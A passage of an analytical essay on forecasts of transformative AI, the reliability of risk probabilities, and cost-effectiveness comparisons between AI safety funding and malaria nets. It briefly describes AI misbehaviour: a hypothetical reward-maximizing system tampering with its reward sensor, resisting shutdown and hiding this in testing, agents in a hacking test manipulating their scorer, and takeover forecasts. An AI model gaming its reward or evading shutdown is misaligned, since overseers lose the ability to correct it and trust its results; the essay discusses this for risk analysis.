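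Prominent people still make such mistakes. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Elon Musk had said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The other two misses were Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code that year. The site selects the most publicized predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Under a strict deadline, a prediction that comes true a few months late also counts as wrong.

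### Forecasts that AI overtook

The ledger's one success was at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, where Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of AI winning gold by 2025 at about 2%, and specialists at about 9%.

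Mathematics then produced a larger surprise. In December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize standard in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than expected. Formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Other forecasts were closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd, a panel member who expected faster progress than most, gave only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

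One early arrival does not prove that a forecast was bad. Someone with a median of 2054 could reasonably have given a 5% chance of arrival by 2026, and events with a 5% chance do happen. It takes many forecasts to show a bias, so Todd compared a range of predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
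| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon, at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
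| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone would have done well by expecting what the leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

He traces his own errors to two causes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, then at the same pace a score of 10% would rise to 20%, not 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

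The five misses in the table all come from one short period when AI progressed faster than its earlier trend, so they should not count as separate lessons. A forecaster who missed that change would have predicted too little progress on nearly every test. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same people might have looked too optimistic. Several of Todd's early numbers were also extrapolations from a trend, and he never offered them as formal forecasts.

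The last row matters for judging forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. The same forecasters who underestimated how well AI would do on the tests were right that the economy would look much as before. AI's better test results had not brought large economic effects, and a forecast of transformative AI is partly about those effects. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) distinguishes the direction in which people think AI is heading from how fast and how far they think it will go. The recent record supports those who expected AI to become much more capable, but it offers less support for any particular date by which AI will have transformed the world.

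### A year of revisions

The AI Futures Project publishes changes to its forecasts. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. By the time he and his co-authors were writing *AI 2027*, his median had moved later, and he regarded 2027 as an early but plausible case. Many news outlets nevertheless reported the scenario as a firm prediction.

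During 2026 the group moved the other way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it to write software. The group gave dates for it again in August.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
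| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came partly from a shorter estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo and colleagues cut it from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 because METR had improved its measure of task length and new models kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he reduced this to one year. That reduction is a judgment about what the evidence means, and a reader could accept all the measurements and still disagree with it.

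In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely moved but that they felt somewhat more confident. Three methods of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive, based on task length, coding speed-ups and company revenue, had given similar answers. Less than three months later, METR's finding surprised them. In August Lifland had put the chance of an Automated Coder at 10% by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. In November he thought it likely that by the end of 2027 AI would also surpass human researchers, which is harder. The agreement among the three methods had been weak evidence because the same group chose the assumptions behind all of them.

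The group's estimates have moved in both directions, which is a good sign, because a forecaster whose estimates always move the same way could have predicted the next revision and should have made it already. But medians that can shift by two years in three months are too unstable to be read to the nearest month. The group's uncertainty is also much wider than its medians suggest. Lifland's 80% interval in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

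Others have revised their forecasts too. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also lists many people who were not persuaded by METR's finding. Tadepalli thinks the AI Futures Project has revised its forecast too far, because its model treats the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability in everything else as just another research milestone.

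### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, his frequent co-author, argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They make the case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They start from the principle that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do. If it bans companies from releasing AI models openly because it puts the chance of extinction at 10%, it must be able to explain where the 10% came from.

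An insurer can justify its estimates with records of past accidents. Those records form a reference class, a set of similar past events whose frequency suggests how likely the next one is. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always takes judgment, and that the method can work even for unusual political events. But they argue that no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI, because we can't learn from the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

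A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid strike has threatened civilization in modern times, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. AI risk depends on inventions and government decisions, for which no comparable theory exists. Some forecasters estimate the computing power that AGI would need from the number of calculations in a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions in such models far weaker than those about asteroids, and the models do not cover loss of control.

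The rest is personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. The participants had months to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

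Wording can produce a larger gap than that. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. When they gave odds and were shown examples, such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

#### Why a good record does not settle it

Forecasters often answer such doubts by pointing to their past success. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can measure skill at judging very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probabilities. One reports them exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the true figure is one in a million. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance that the exact forecaster scores better.

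The task is harder in the example than it has to be, because the two forecasters judge different events. If they judged the same events, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the first of those rules, which scores the logarithm of the probability. That is still more than anyone makes, so the objection holds.

They also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives unsure forecasters a reason to err upwards, because the penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that happens is unlimited.

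### How far the case reaches

These arguments are about extinction, so they weigh heavily against the last steps in Carlsmith's estimate, where he had to guess whether people would permanently lose control. They weigh less against forecasts of when AI will arrive.

The problem of very unlikely events hardly applies to a probability like 20%. If events of some kind happen 20% of the time, a forecaster who consistently gives them 20% will very probably have a better score after about two dozen forecasts than one who gives them 50%. People can also check arrival forecasts within a year or two against intermediate results, such as test scores and revenue. Todd's comparison shows that such checks can reveal errors and that a forecaster can correct them.

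Both lack a reference class because nobody has seen human-level AI arrive. Skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting that arrival. The 69-year gap between two wordings of nearly the same question is further evidence that many people hold their arrival dates loosely. So an arrival probability can indicate the order of magnitude, such as 20% rather than 1%, without being precise enough to distinguish 20% from 25%.

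#### Replies from forecasters

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, accepts much of the criticism. In her AI Impacts article, she says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. The first is that people used to assume nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys showed that this was false. The second is that governments have to guess how large a technology's benefits and harms will be, even if only implicitly, when they decide whether to hurry it or regulate it.

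She also answers the charge that worried researchers are more likely to take part. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 people whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and nearly everyone who began the survey finished it. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, both overall and among people who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result, but it doesn't show that the result is correct, since people who have hardly considered a question are unlikely to know the answer.

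Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable. An official who says a catastrophe "could happen" can never be wrong, but if the official says 10%, and makes many such forecasts, others can check how accurate the forecasts are. She recommends using probabilities alongside scenarios and written predictions.

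If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would do more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. That is sensible where such policies exist, but some measures would do more good than harm only if the risk is substantial, and anyone who rejects those measures is also relying on an estimate of the risk.

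#### What Narayanan and Kapoor say now

Their recent work focuses more on a particular event than on a probability. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said it is still right to treat AI as a normal technology unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He said people should take that possibility seriously, but he denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

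In an autumn note, Narayanan explained why Anthropic's figures on automated research had not convinced him that an intelligence explosion was near. AI can complete individual tasks without automating the whole process, and an automated process does not guarantee faster progress. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He considers this human bottleneck useful because it keeps people in control. A closed loop in which AI builds its successor could remove the bottleneck, and he suggests that regulators focus on that loop instead of thresholds of computing power or harm.

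Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization called STABL on November 10 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI a transformative technology but expect people and institutions to adapt slowly, which would limit how fast society changes. STABL's work will include gathering evidence on the prospects of self-improving AI. They and the AI Futures Project therefore now disagree about how quickly AI's abilities turn into effects, rather than about whether AI could matter enormously, and evidence about that speed can accumulate year by year.

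### Combining views for one date

Well-informed groups often disagree even about a precisely worded question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, six years' worth of AI advances would happen in two. People who specialize in forecasting AI gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. For a reader with no special knowledge, choosing one group and ignoring the other would amount to being certain about who is right.

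Ord prefers to combine the forecasts. In his Forethought essay, he argues that because so many clever and informed people disagree, anyone with a narrow range of dates must be giving their opponents too little credit. He thinks it is reasonable to mix the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. Their medians are far apart, but each gives some probability to the others' dates.

Mixing forecasts means averaging their probabilities for a fixed date. Averaging the dates themselves can produce a date that nobody expects. If one person is sure that AI will arrive in 2030 and another is sure it will arrive in 2060, the average is 2045, which both consider wrong. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and no increase until 2060, which represents the disagreement correctly.

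Suppose three forecasters put the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2031 at 70%, 20% and 8%. These numbers are invented, but someone close to the AI Futures Project, Ord, and a cautious LEAP expert might respectively give similar ones. With equal weights, the average is (70 + 20 + 8) ÷ 3, or about 33%. If the 70% forecast gets a tenth of the weight and the other two split the rest equally, the average falls to 0.1 × 70 + 0.45 × 20 + 0.45 × 8, or about 20%.

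| Weight on the 70% forecast | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| One tenth | 20% |
| One third | 33% |
| One half | 42% |

Every result in the table is a moderate probability. The combined figure passes 50% only if the highest forecast gets almost two-thirds of the weight, and it falls below 10% only if the 8% forecast gets most of it. So a reader who is unsure how to weight the forecasts may still know enough to reject both "almost certainly not by 2031" and "probably by 2031".

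Forecasters' track records help somewhat in choosing the weights. People who expected fast progress have recently predicted test scores and revenue better, which is a reason to give the 70% more than a token weight. But cautious forecasters were right about the wider economy, and earlier generations of AI researchers predicted advances decades too early. A weight above a tenth but below a half seems reasonable, because the group behind the 70% forecast recent progress fairly well, but its forecast also requires very rapid progress beyond AI research.

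Readers should check three things before averaging forecasts. The first is whether the forecasts predict the same event, since a date for an Automated Coder is not a date for transformative AI. The second is whether any forecast depends on a condition, which has to be removed. For example, if a forecast gives a 70% chance of arrival by the end of 2031 assuming no deliberate slowdown, and a reader sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay arrival past then, the figure falls to 56%. The third is whether the forecasts are independent. Ten bloggers who all revised their estimates after reading the same METR report should not get ten times the weight of one careful forecaster who hasn't.

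### The working distribution

The figures in the working distribution (20% by 2031, a further 30% by 2038, and 50% later or never) come from Ord. His forecast is practical to use because it concerns a change in the world and lies between the AI Futures Project's dates and LEAP's. It is also very broad, with an 80% interval that runs from three to a hundred years after spring 2026.

It is still one philosopher's judgment, with no model behind it that others could test. Kokotajlo's distribution from about the same time had a similar shape but earlier dates. He put the chance of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks at 27% by 2028 and 50% by 2030, with a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. LEAP's AGI dates, taken alone, would justify a figure well below 20% for 2031.

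The working distribution also predates the evidence from November 2026. Someone who started from it and gave METR's finding a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the chance of arrival by 2031 from 20% to 33%. A ratio of 1.5 would raise it to 27%, and a ratio of 4 to 50%.

If the ratio is 2 and the later periods keep their relative probabilities, the chance of transformative AI becomes 33% by 2031 and 25% between then and 2038. The median moves from 2038 to about 2036, but there is still a 42% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2038 or never.

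## Turning a moderate probability into a priority

How much to spend on the risks of transformative AI depends partly on the chance that it arrives by 2031, whether that is 20% or 33%. It also depends on how bad the outcome could be, how much other people are already doing, and whether more work would help. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky had to weigh all of this for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), and he published his reasoning.

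### Karnofsky's decision in 2016

Karnofsky was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He also granted much of the objection, acknowledging that the question involved long timelines, "relatively vague concepts" and little detailed public analysis, all of which he associated with developments that are nearly impossible to forecast.

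He started with a survey of leading AI researchers. Their answers implied a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024 (median) or 2034 (mean). He gave the survey little weight because most of them seemed to be answering off the cuff. Estimates of when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power did not help much either.

Karnofsky relied mainly on long conversations with three friends who were young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three others drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. None of the problems clearly needed many major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further study of the human brain. Karnofsky concluded that one to three more advances as general as deep learning might be enough. The group's estimates put the chance at 10% or more.

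Karnofsky could not publish these conversations and did not expect outsiders to find the figure convincing. He also knew that his advisers were not a representative sample. Amodei went on to run Anthropic, which fits both Karnofsky's view that these advisers were well informed and the worry that such people are too enthusiastic about their own field.

#### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

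Open Philanthropy judged causes by how much was at stake, how little others were doing, and how much good extra work could do. Karnofsky applied these tests to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

On importance, he was most concerned about misuse and accidents that could cause a global catastrophe. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, since he expected people to take precautions. But he thought the stakes were so much higher than in the US policy issues he had studied that AI risk was more important, even with only a 10% chance of mattering within 20 years. If that chance had been negligible, he would still have made AI risk a focus area but ranked it lower.

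He considered the cause neglected because only a few organizations worked on it, and they had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. He conceded that AI companies might eventually do all the necessary work themselves.

Tractability was his "biggest reservation". He had long given weight to an argument close to Ng's, that AI would change so much before it became transformative that technical work done now would be irrelevant. He came to think this argument was much weaker if transformative AI might be less than 20 years away. His conversations had also persuaded him that some technical problems were worth studying whatever the date. For example, a system that learns by maximizing a numerical reward might discover that it can tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and might then avoid being shut down or repaired. Such a system could look safe in testing because it would not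 behave this way until it was capable enough.

Ten years later, agents in OpenAI's hacking test tried to manipulate the program that scored them. Karnofsky had therefore described a real kind of failure well before it happened on that scale, which counts against the claim that nobody could identify useful questions in advance. His example does not show that early research made AI safer, since a decade of work had not prevented the incident.

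His commitment was also easier to reverse than the word "priority" suggests. It consisted mostly of senior staff time, and he planned to review it after about a year. His organization also looked for critics, asking 35 AI researchers for a conversation and speaking to 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined. He worried that he was in an echo chamber, and that publicity about AI risk could lead to exaggerated news coverage and premature regulation.

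### Why he denied it was a Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to save a trillion lives in return. Even if you give his story only one chance in a billion, the expected benefit is a thousand lives, which is worth more than a wallet. If you choose a lower probability, he can offset it by promising more lives. So anyone who decides by multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous stake can be talked into almost anything.

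Karnofsky had himself made this criticism of earlier arguments for working on AI risk. He still agreed that a probability isn't reasonably high just because no one can prove it is very low. But he thought his 10% was more than a guess. His team had explored every source of evidence it could find, and a longer and more varied list of open problems, or lower estimates from his advisers, would have reduced the figure.

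He also believed that he could tell a 10% chance from a 5% one. He gave a 5% chance or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, though without an investigation this might have looked as likely as his AI prediction. He expected it would take at least another six to twelve months of work to bring his AI estimate below 10%.

This is a good defence of the arrival probability, but a decision also depends on how likely a catastrophe is once such AI arrives and how much a given piece of work would reduce that chance. Karnofsky gave no figure for either.

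### A worked example

Suppose someone proposes a $1 billion programme to reduce the risk from advanced AI. Every input below is an assumption.

| Assumption | Value | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives by 2031 | 20% | Forecasts that differ widely |
| It causes a catastrophe, given that it arrives | 5% | Expert opinion, with no past cases |
| Share of that risk the programme removes | 0.1% | Nothing; the figure is only an illustration |
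| People who would die | 8 billion | Roughly the world's population, if the catastrophe kills everyone |

The expected number of lives saved is 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.001 × 8 billion, or 80,000, so the $1 billion programme costs $12,500 per life. With a 1% chance of arrival and the other assumptions unchanged, it saves 4,000 expected lives at $250,000 each.

One standard of comparison is the "value of a statistical life", which US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, explains it with a group of 100,000 people who are each willing to pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The figure measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of saving a particular person from certain death.

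*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US Department of Health and Human Services' central value of a statistical life as $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million.

A donor can save lives far more cheaply than that. GiveWell researches charities to find those that do the most good per dollar. According to its *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), a $276 million grant for insecticide-treated bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo should prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100. GiveWell (2026) also estimates that the more than $1 billion it has directed to malaria prevention over 19 years will save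 more than 235,000 lives, which is a similar cost per life.

At a 20% arrival probability, the AI programme costs $12,500 per life, which is less than a thousandth of the regulatory value but three times as much as the nets. At 1%, it costs $250,000 per life, which is still only 1/56 of the regulatory value but about 60 times as much as the nets. In this example, a government asking whether the programme is worth its cost would approve it at either probability, while a donor who wanted only to save the most lives would buy nets in both cases.

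### The chance of catastrophe, given arrival

The 5% matches the median estimate AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). For the same study, the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the question. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, but people who attend a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than most.

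*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the survey question. The models learned from human writing, including writing about this risk, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

Individual estimates vary even more than group estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The next table replaces the example's 5% with several of these figures and keeps the other assumptions the same.

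| Source of the estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | More than $6.25 million |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | $164,000 |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5% | $12,500 |
| Language models, 2026 | 10% | $6,250 |
| Mean of AI researchers, 2023 | 16.2% | $3,900 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | $626 |

The programme looks more expensive than bed nets if the estimate uses the survey's median answer, and slightly cheaper if it uses the mean. Someone who gave every respondent equal weight would use the mean, because combining forecasts equally means averaging their probabilities. But a few very high answers can raise a mean a great deal.

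The calculation requires the chance of disaster if such AI arrives, which is not quite what these figures measure. Survey respondents estimated the overall chance, which already allows for the possibility that it never arrives, so the chance given arrival should be higher. Carlsmith's total of about 5%, for example, rises to 7.9% if the dangerous systems he describes are assumed to be feasible. However, the survey question also covered outcomes in which people lose power but survive, so counting every catastrophe as 8 billion deaths overstates the loss of life.

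Another question in the survey did ask about the outcome if AI outperformed humans at every task. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. This supports using a figure of a few per cent or more, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies, because even a large number of opinions is not a measurement of the risk.

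### What the programme would achieve

The arrival probability can be based on forecasts, and the chance of catastrophe on surveys and threat models. The 0.1% figure isn't based on any evidence, even though the result is just as sensitive to it.

| Share of the risk removed | Cost per life at 20% arrival | Cost per life at 1% arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $125 | $2,500 |
| 1% | $1,250 | $25,000 |
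| 0.1% | $12,500 | $250,000 |
| 0.01% | $125,000 | $2.5 million |
| 0.0001% | $12.5 million | $250 million |
| None | No lives saved | No lives saved |

To match the nets, the programme would have to remove about 0.3% of the risk if the chance of arrival is 20%, or about 6% if it is 1%. Which of these probabilities is right therefore affects whether the programme is better than the nets only if it would remove between 0.3% and 6% of the risk. Someone who cannot say whether a programme would remove 10% of the risk or 0.01% will learn little from a better forecast of the date. Raising the chance of arrival to 33%, as METR's finding might justify, lowers the cost in the original example only from $12,500 to about $7,600.

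Ng's complaint that he did not know how to work on the problem productively is strongest here. Progress in AI has made the probability of advanced AI arriving easier to defend, and the incidents of 2026 have made some of the dangers easier to describe, but neither shows what a billion dollars of funding would achieve.

The contrast with bed nets is large. *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* explains that GiveWell usually starts with randomized trials. For the Congo grant, it also analysed a national survey and found that earlier net campaigns had reduced malaria infections by about as much as it had predicted. It then hired a local firm to interview households and community leaders, who confirmed records of the nets people had received.

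Even so, GiveWell's best guess that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark is uncertain, and the middle half of its estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. If the cost of averting a death varies in proportion, it ranges from roughly $3,200 to $12,200. That is almost a factor of four for one of the best-studied programmes in charity. For an AI programme, a range that reflected the uncertainty could easily span a factor of a hundred.

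Researchers can't run a controlled trial to measure how much a safety programme reduces the risk of catastrophe, because there is only one world to test it on. They can measure intermediate results, such as whether a new monitoring method catches more misbehaviour in tests, which would be useful evidence that the method works as intended. But putting a percentage on how much it reduces catastrophic risk still requires guessing which systems will be dangerous, whether companies will use the method on them, and whether anyone will act on its warnings.

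A funder can make the guess easier to criticize by first estimating what the whole field could achieve. If $100 billion of work would remove a tenth of the risk, each billion would remove an average of 0.1% of the risk. The early billions should do more than the later ones if the best projects get funding first. A critic can then argue that $100 billion would achieve far less, or that most of the benefit would come from work companies will do anyway.

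The last point matters for any programme. GiveWell's grant will buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell expects it to increase the number that reach people by only 46 million, partly because other funders will change what they pay for. Estimates of a safety programme's effect need the same correction, because its researchers might otherwise have done similar work at an AI company, and that company might have fixed the problem anyway for commercial reasons. Karnofsky's argument that the work was neglected is now ten years old, and AI companies and government institutes have since taken up a good deal of it.

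A programme can also make things worse. Suppose a programme is equally likely to remove 0.3% of the risk or to add 0.1%. Its average effect is to remove 0.1%, as in the example, but it has an even chance of doing harm. Karnofsky feared that clumsy work on AI risk would turn leading researchers against the subject, so an estimate that assumes a programme will either help or have no effect is probably too optimistic.

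### Chappell's argument without the multiplication

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell offers an argument that needs almost none of these numbers. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, posted in January 2026, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. People will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance within five years.
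2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities, humanity could gradually lose power.
4. People should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or disempowerment, and a 1% chance within a decade of a technology that humanity might not survive is such a risk.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures, though he doesn't specify which ones. He is arguing against people who think the subject isn't worth discussing at all.

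A commenter who works as an AI researcher rejected the 1%, arguing that the chance in any one decade is far lower. The commenter also argued that progress in language models is not evidence for superintelligence, because the models cannot recognize which abilities they lack and try to learn them. The commenter pointed to the 1840s, when Charles Babbage's design for the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer, made rapid progress seem likely, but the first general-purpose digital computer appeared a century later.

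Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has surprised almost everyone and some experts think it could be near. People in the 1840s would have been right to give continued rapid progress a small but real chance, even though it did not happen. Chappell's argument is the better one because it requires only a probability above 1%, and nearly every forecast discussed so far gives human-level or transformative AI more than that within a decade. AI's results in mathematics and research during 2026 have also made it harder to dismiss current methods as irrelevant.

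His second step is weaker. A lack of confidence that humanity would survive is compatible with a 10% chance of disaster or a 0.1% chance. Karnofsky's principle applies here, since a lack of proof that the danger is small does not show that it is large. Either probability would justify investigating, but 10% would justify a much larger budget.

The same commenter argued that AI safety would still be a poor cause at a probability of 1%, because companies and governments already take it seriously and nobody can study a technology that does not exist. Karnofsky's tampering example partly answers the second point. Chappell replied that he did not know enough about safety research to comment. Chappell's argument therefore shows that AI risk deserves consideration and some research, but it cannot support any particular precaution until someone shows that the precaution would work.

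### Expected value when the probabilities are soft

In the worked example, the chance that the programme prevents a catastrophe is 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. If the probability of arrival is 1% instead of 20%, the chance falls to 1 in 2 million. So even with a moderate probability of arrival, a funder can be paying for a very small chance of a very large benefit, which looks more like the mugging than Karnofsky's 10% did.

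Regulators routinely require measures that reduce each person's risk by only 1 in 100,000, so a small probability is not in itself a reason to reject a measure. But those measures cover millions of people whose risks are largely separate, so regulators can be fairly sure of saving someone. The AI programme would almost certainly save no one, with a very small chance of saving everyone. A person can reasonably refuse to judge such a gamble by the average number of lives it would save.

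The refusal is less reasonable for someone deciding about the whole field. If many programmes together would remove a tenth of the risk, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Each programme could look like a hopeless gamble on its own even though the whole set was a sensible precaution. A government is closer than an individual donor to deciding about the whole set.

Chappell responds to Pascal's mugging by assigning astronomical promises proportionately negligible probabilities. If a promise a thousand times larger is at least a thousand times less believable, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. Chappell finds the case for reducing existential risk much more credible than a mugger's story, but says he has little to add for anyone who doesn't share that judgment. The dispute therefore remains unsettled, because the rule provides no way to tell astronomical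 fantasies from real dangers.

#### Ambiguity aversion

Many people dislike acting on probabilities they do not know, a preference called ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather draw from the first urn, whether the prize is for red or for black. No single estimate for the second urn can explain this, since red and black cannot both have less than a 50% chance. Some philosophers and economists defend ambiguity aversion as reasonable caution.

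One way to act on it is to judge each option by the least favourable probability in its range. Suppose the chance of catastrophe, if advanced AI arrives, could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, and the programme is known to remove 0.1% of that risk. The cautious planner uses 20%, so the cost per life saved falls from $12,500 to $3,125. Suppose instead that the risk is known but the programme might remove anywhere from none to 0.2% of it. The cautious planner then assumes it removes none and doesn't fund it.

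Ambiguity about the danger is therefore a reason to do more, so it is a mistake to say that the risk is too uncertain to act on. Doubt about whether the proposed work would help is a real objection, because ambiguity about a remedy is a reason to do less. Funding research into what would help can partly answer that objection.

#### Counting an uncertain benefit as zero

Leaving an uncertain quantity out of a calculation amounts to setting it to zero. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) describes how the EPA announced in January 2026 that it would no longer put a dollar value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, citing uncertainty in the estimates. As a result, those effects had no monetary value in the agency's analysis of whether to relax air pollution standards.

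Treating AI risk the same way would be a mistake, since hardly anyone who has studied the question thinks the chance of catastrophe is exactly zero. But the comparison does not support every AI programme. The EPA expected the health effects to occur and was uncertain how to value them, whereas an AI programme might have no effect.

Luck is another reason to mark down rough estimates that look good. Suppose ten programmes all cost $10,000 per life saved, but each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The programme that looks best might seem to cost only $1,000, but a donor who picks it will still pay $10,000 per life. The less evidence there is for an estimate, the more likely it is to look good by luck. So $12,500 for a programme with an invented effect is not directly comparable with $4,100 for nets that researchers have tested for years.

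### Whether future generations need to count

The worked example counts only people alive now, whereas some arguments for reducing extinction risk rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches large sums on the same basis in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from a value of about $10 million per life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. In most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified without placing any value on future generations.

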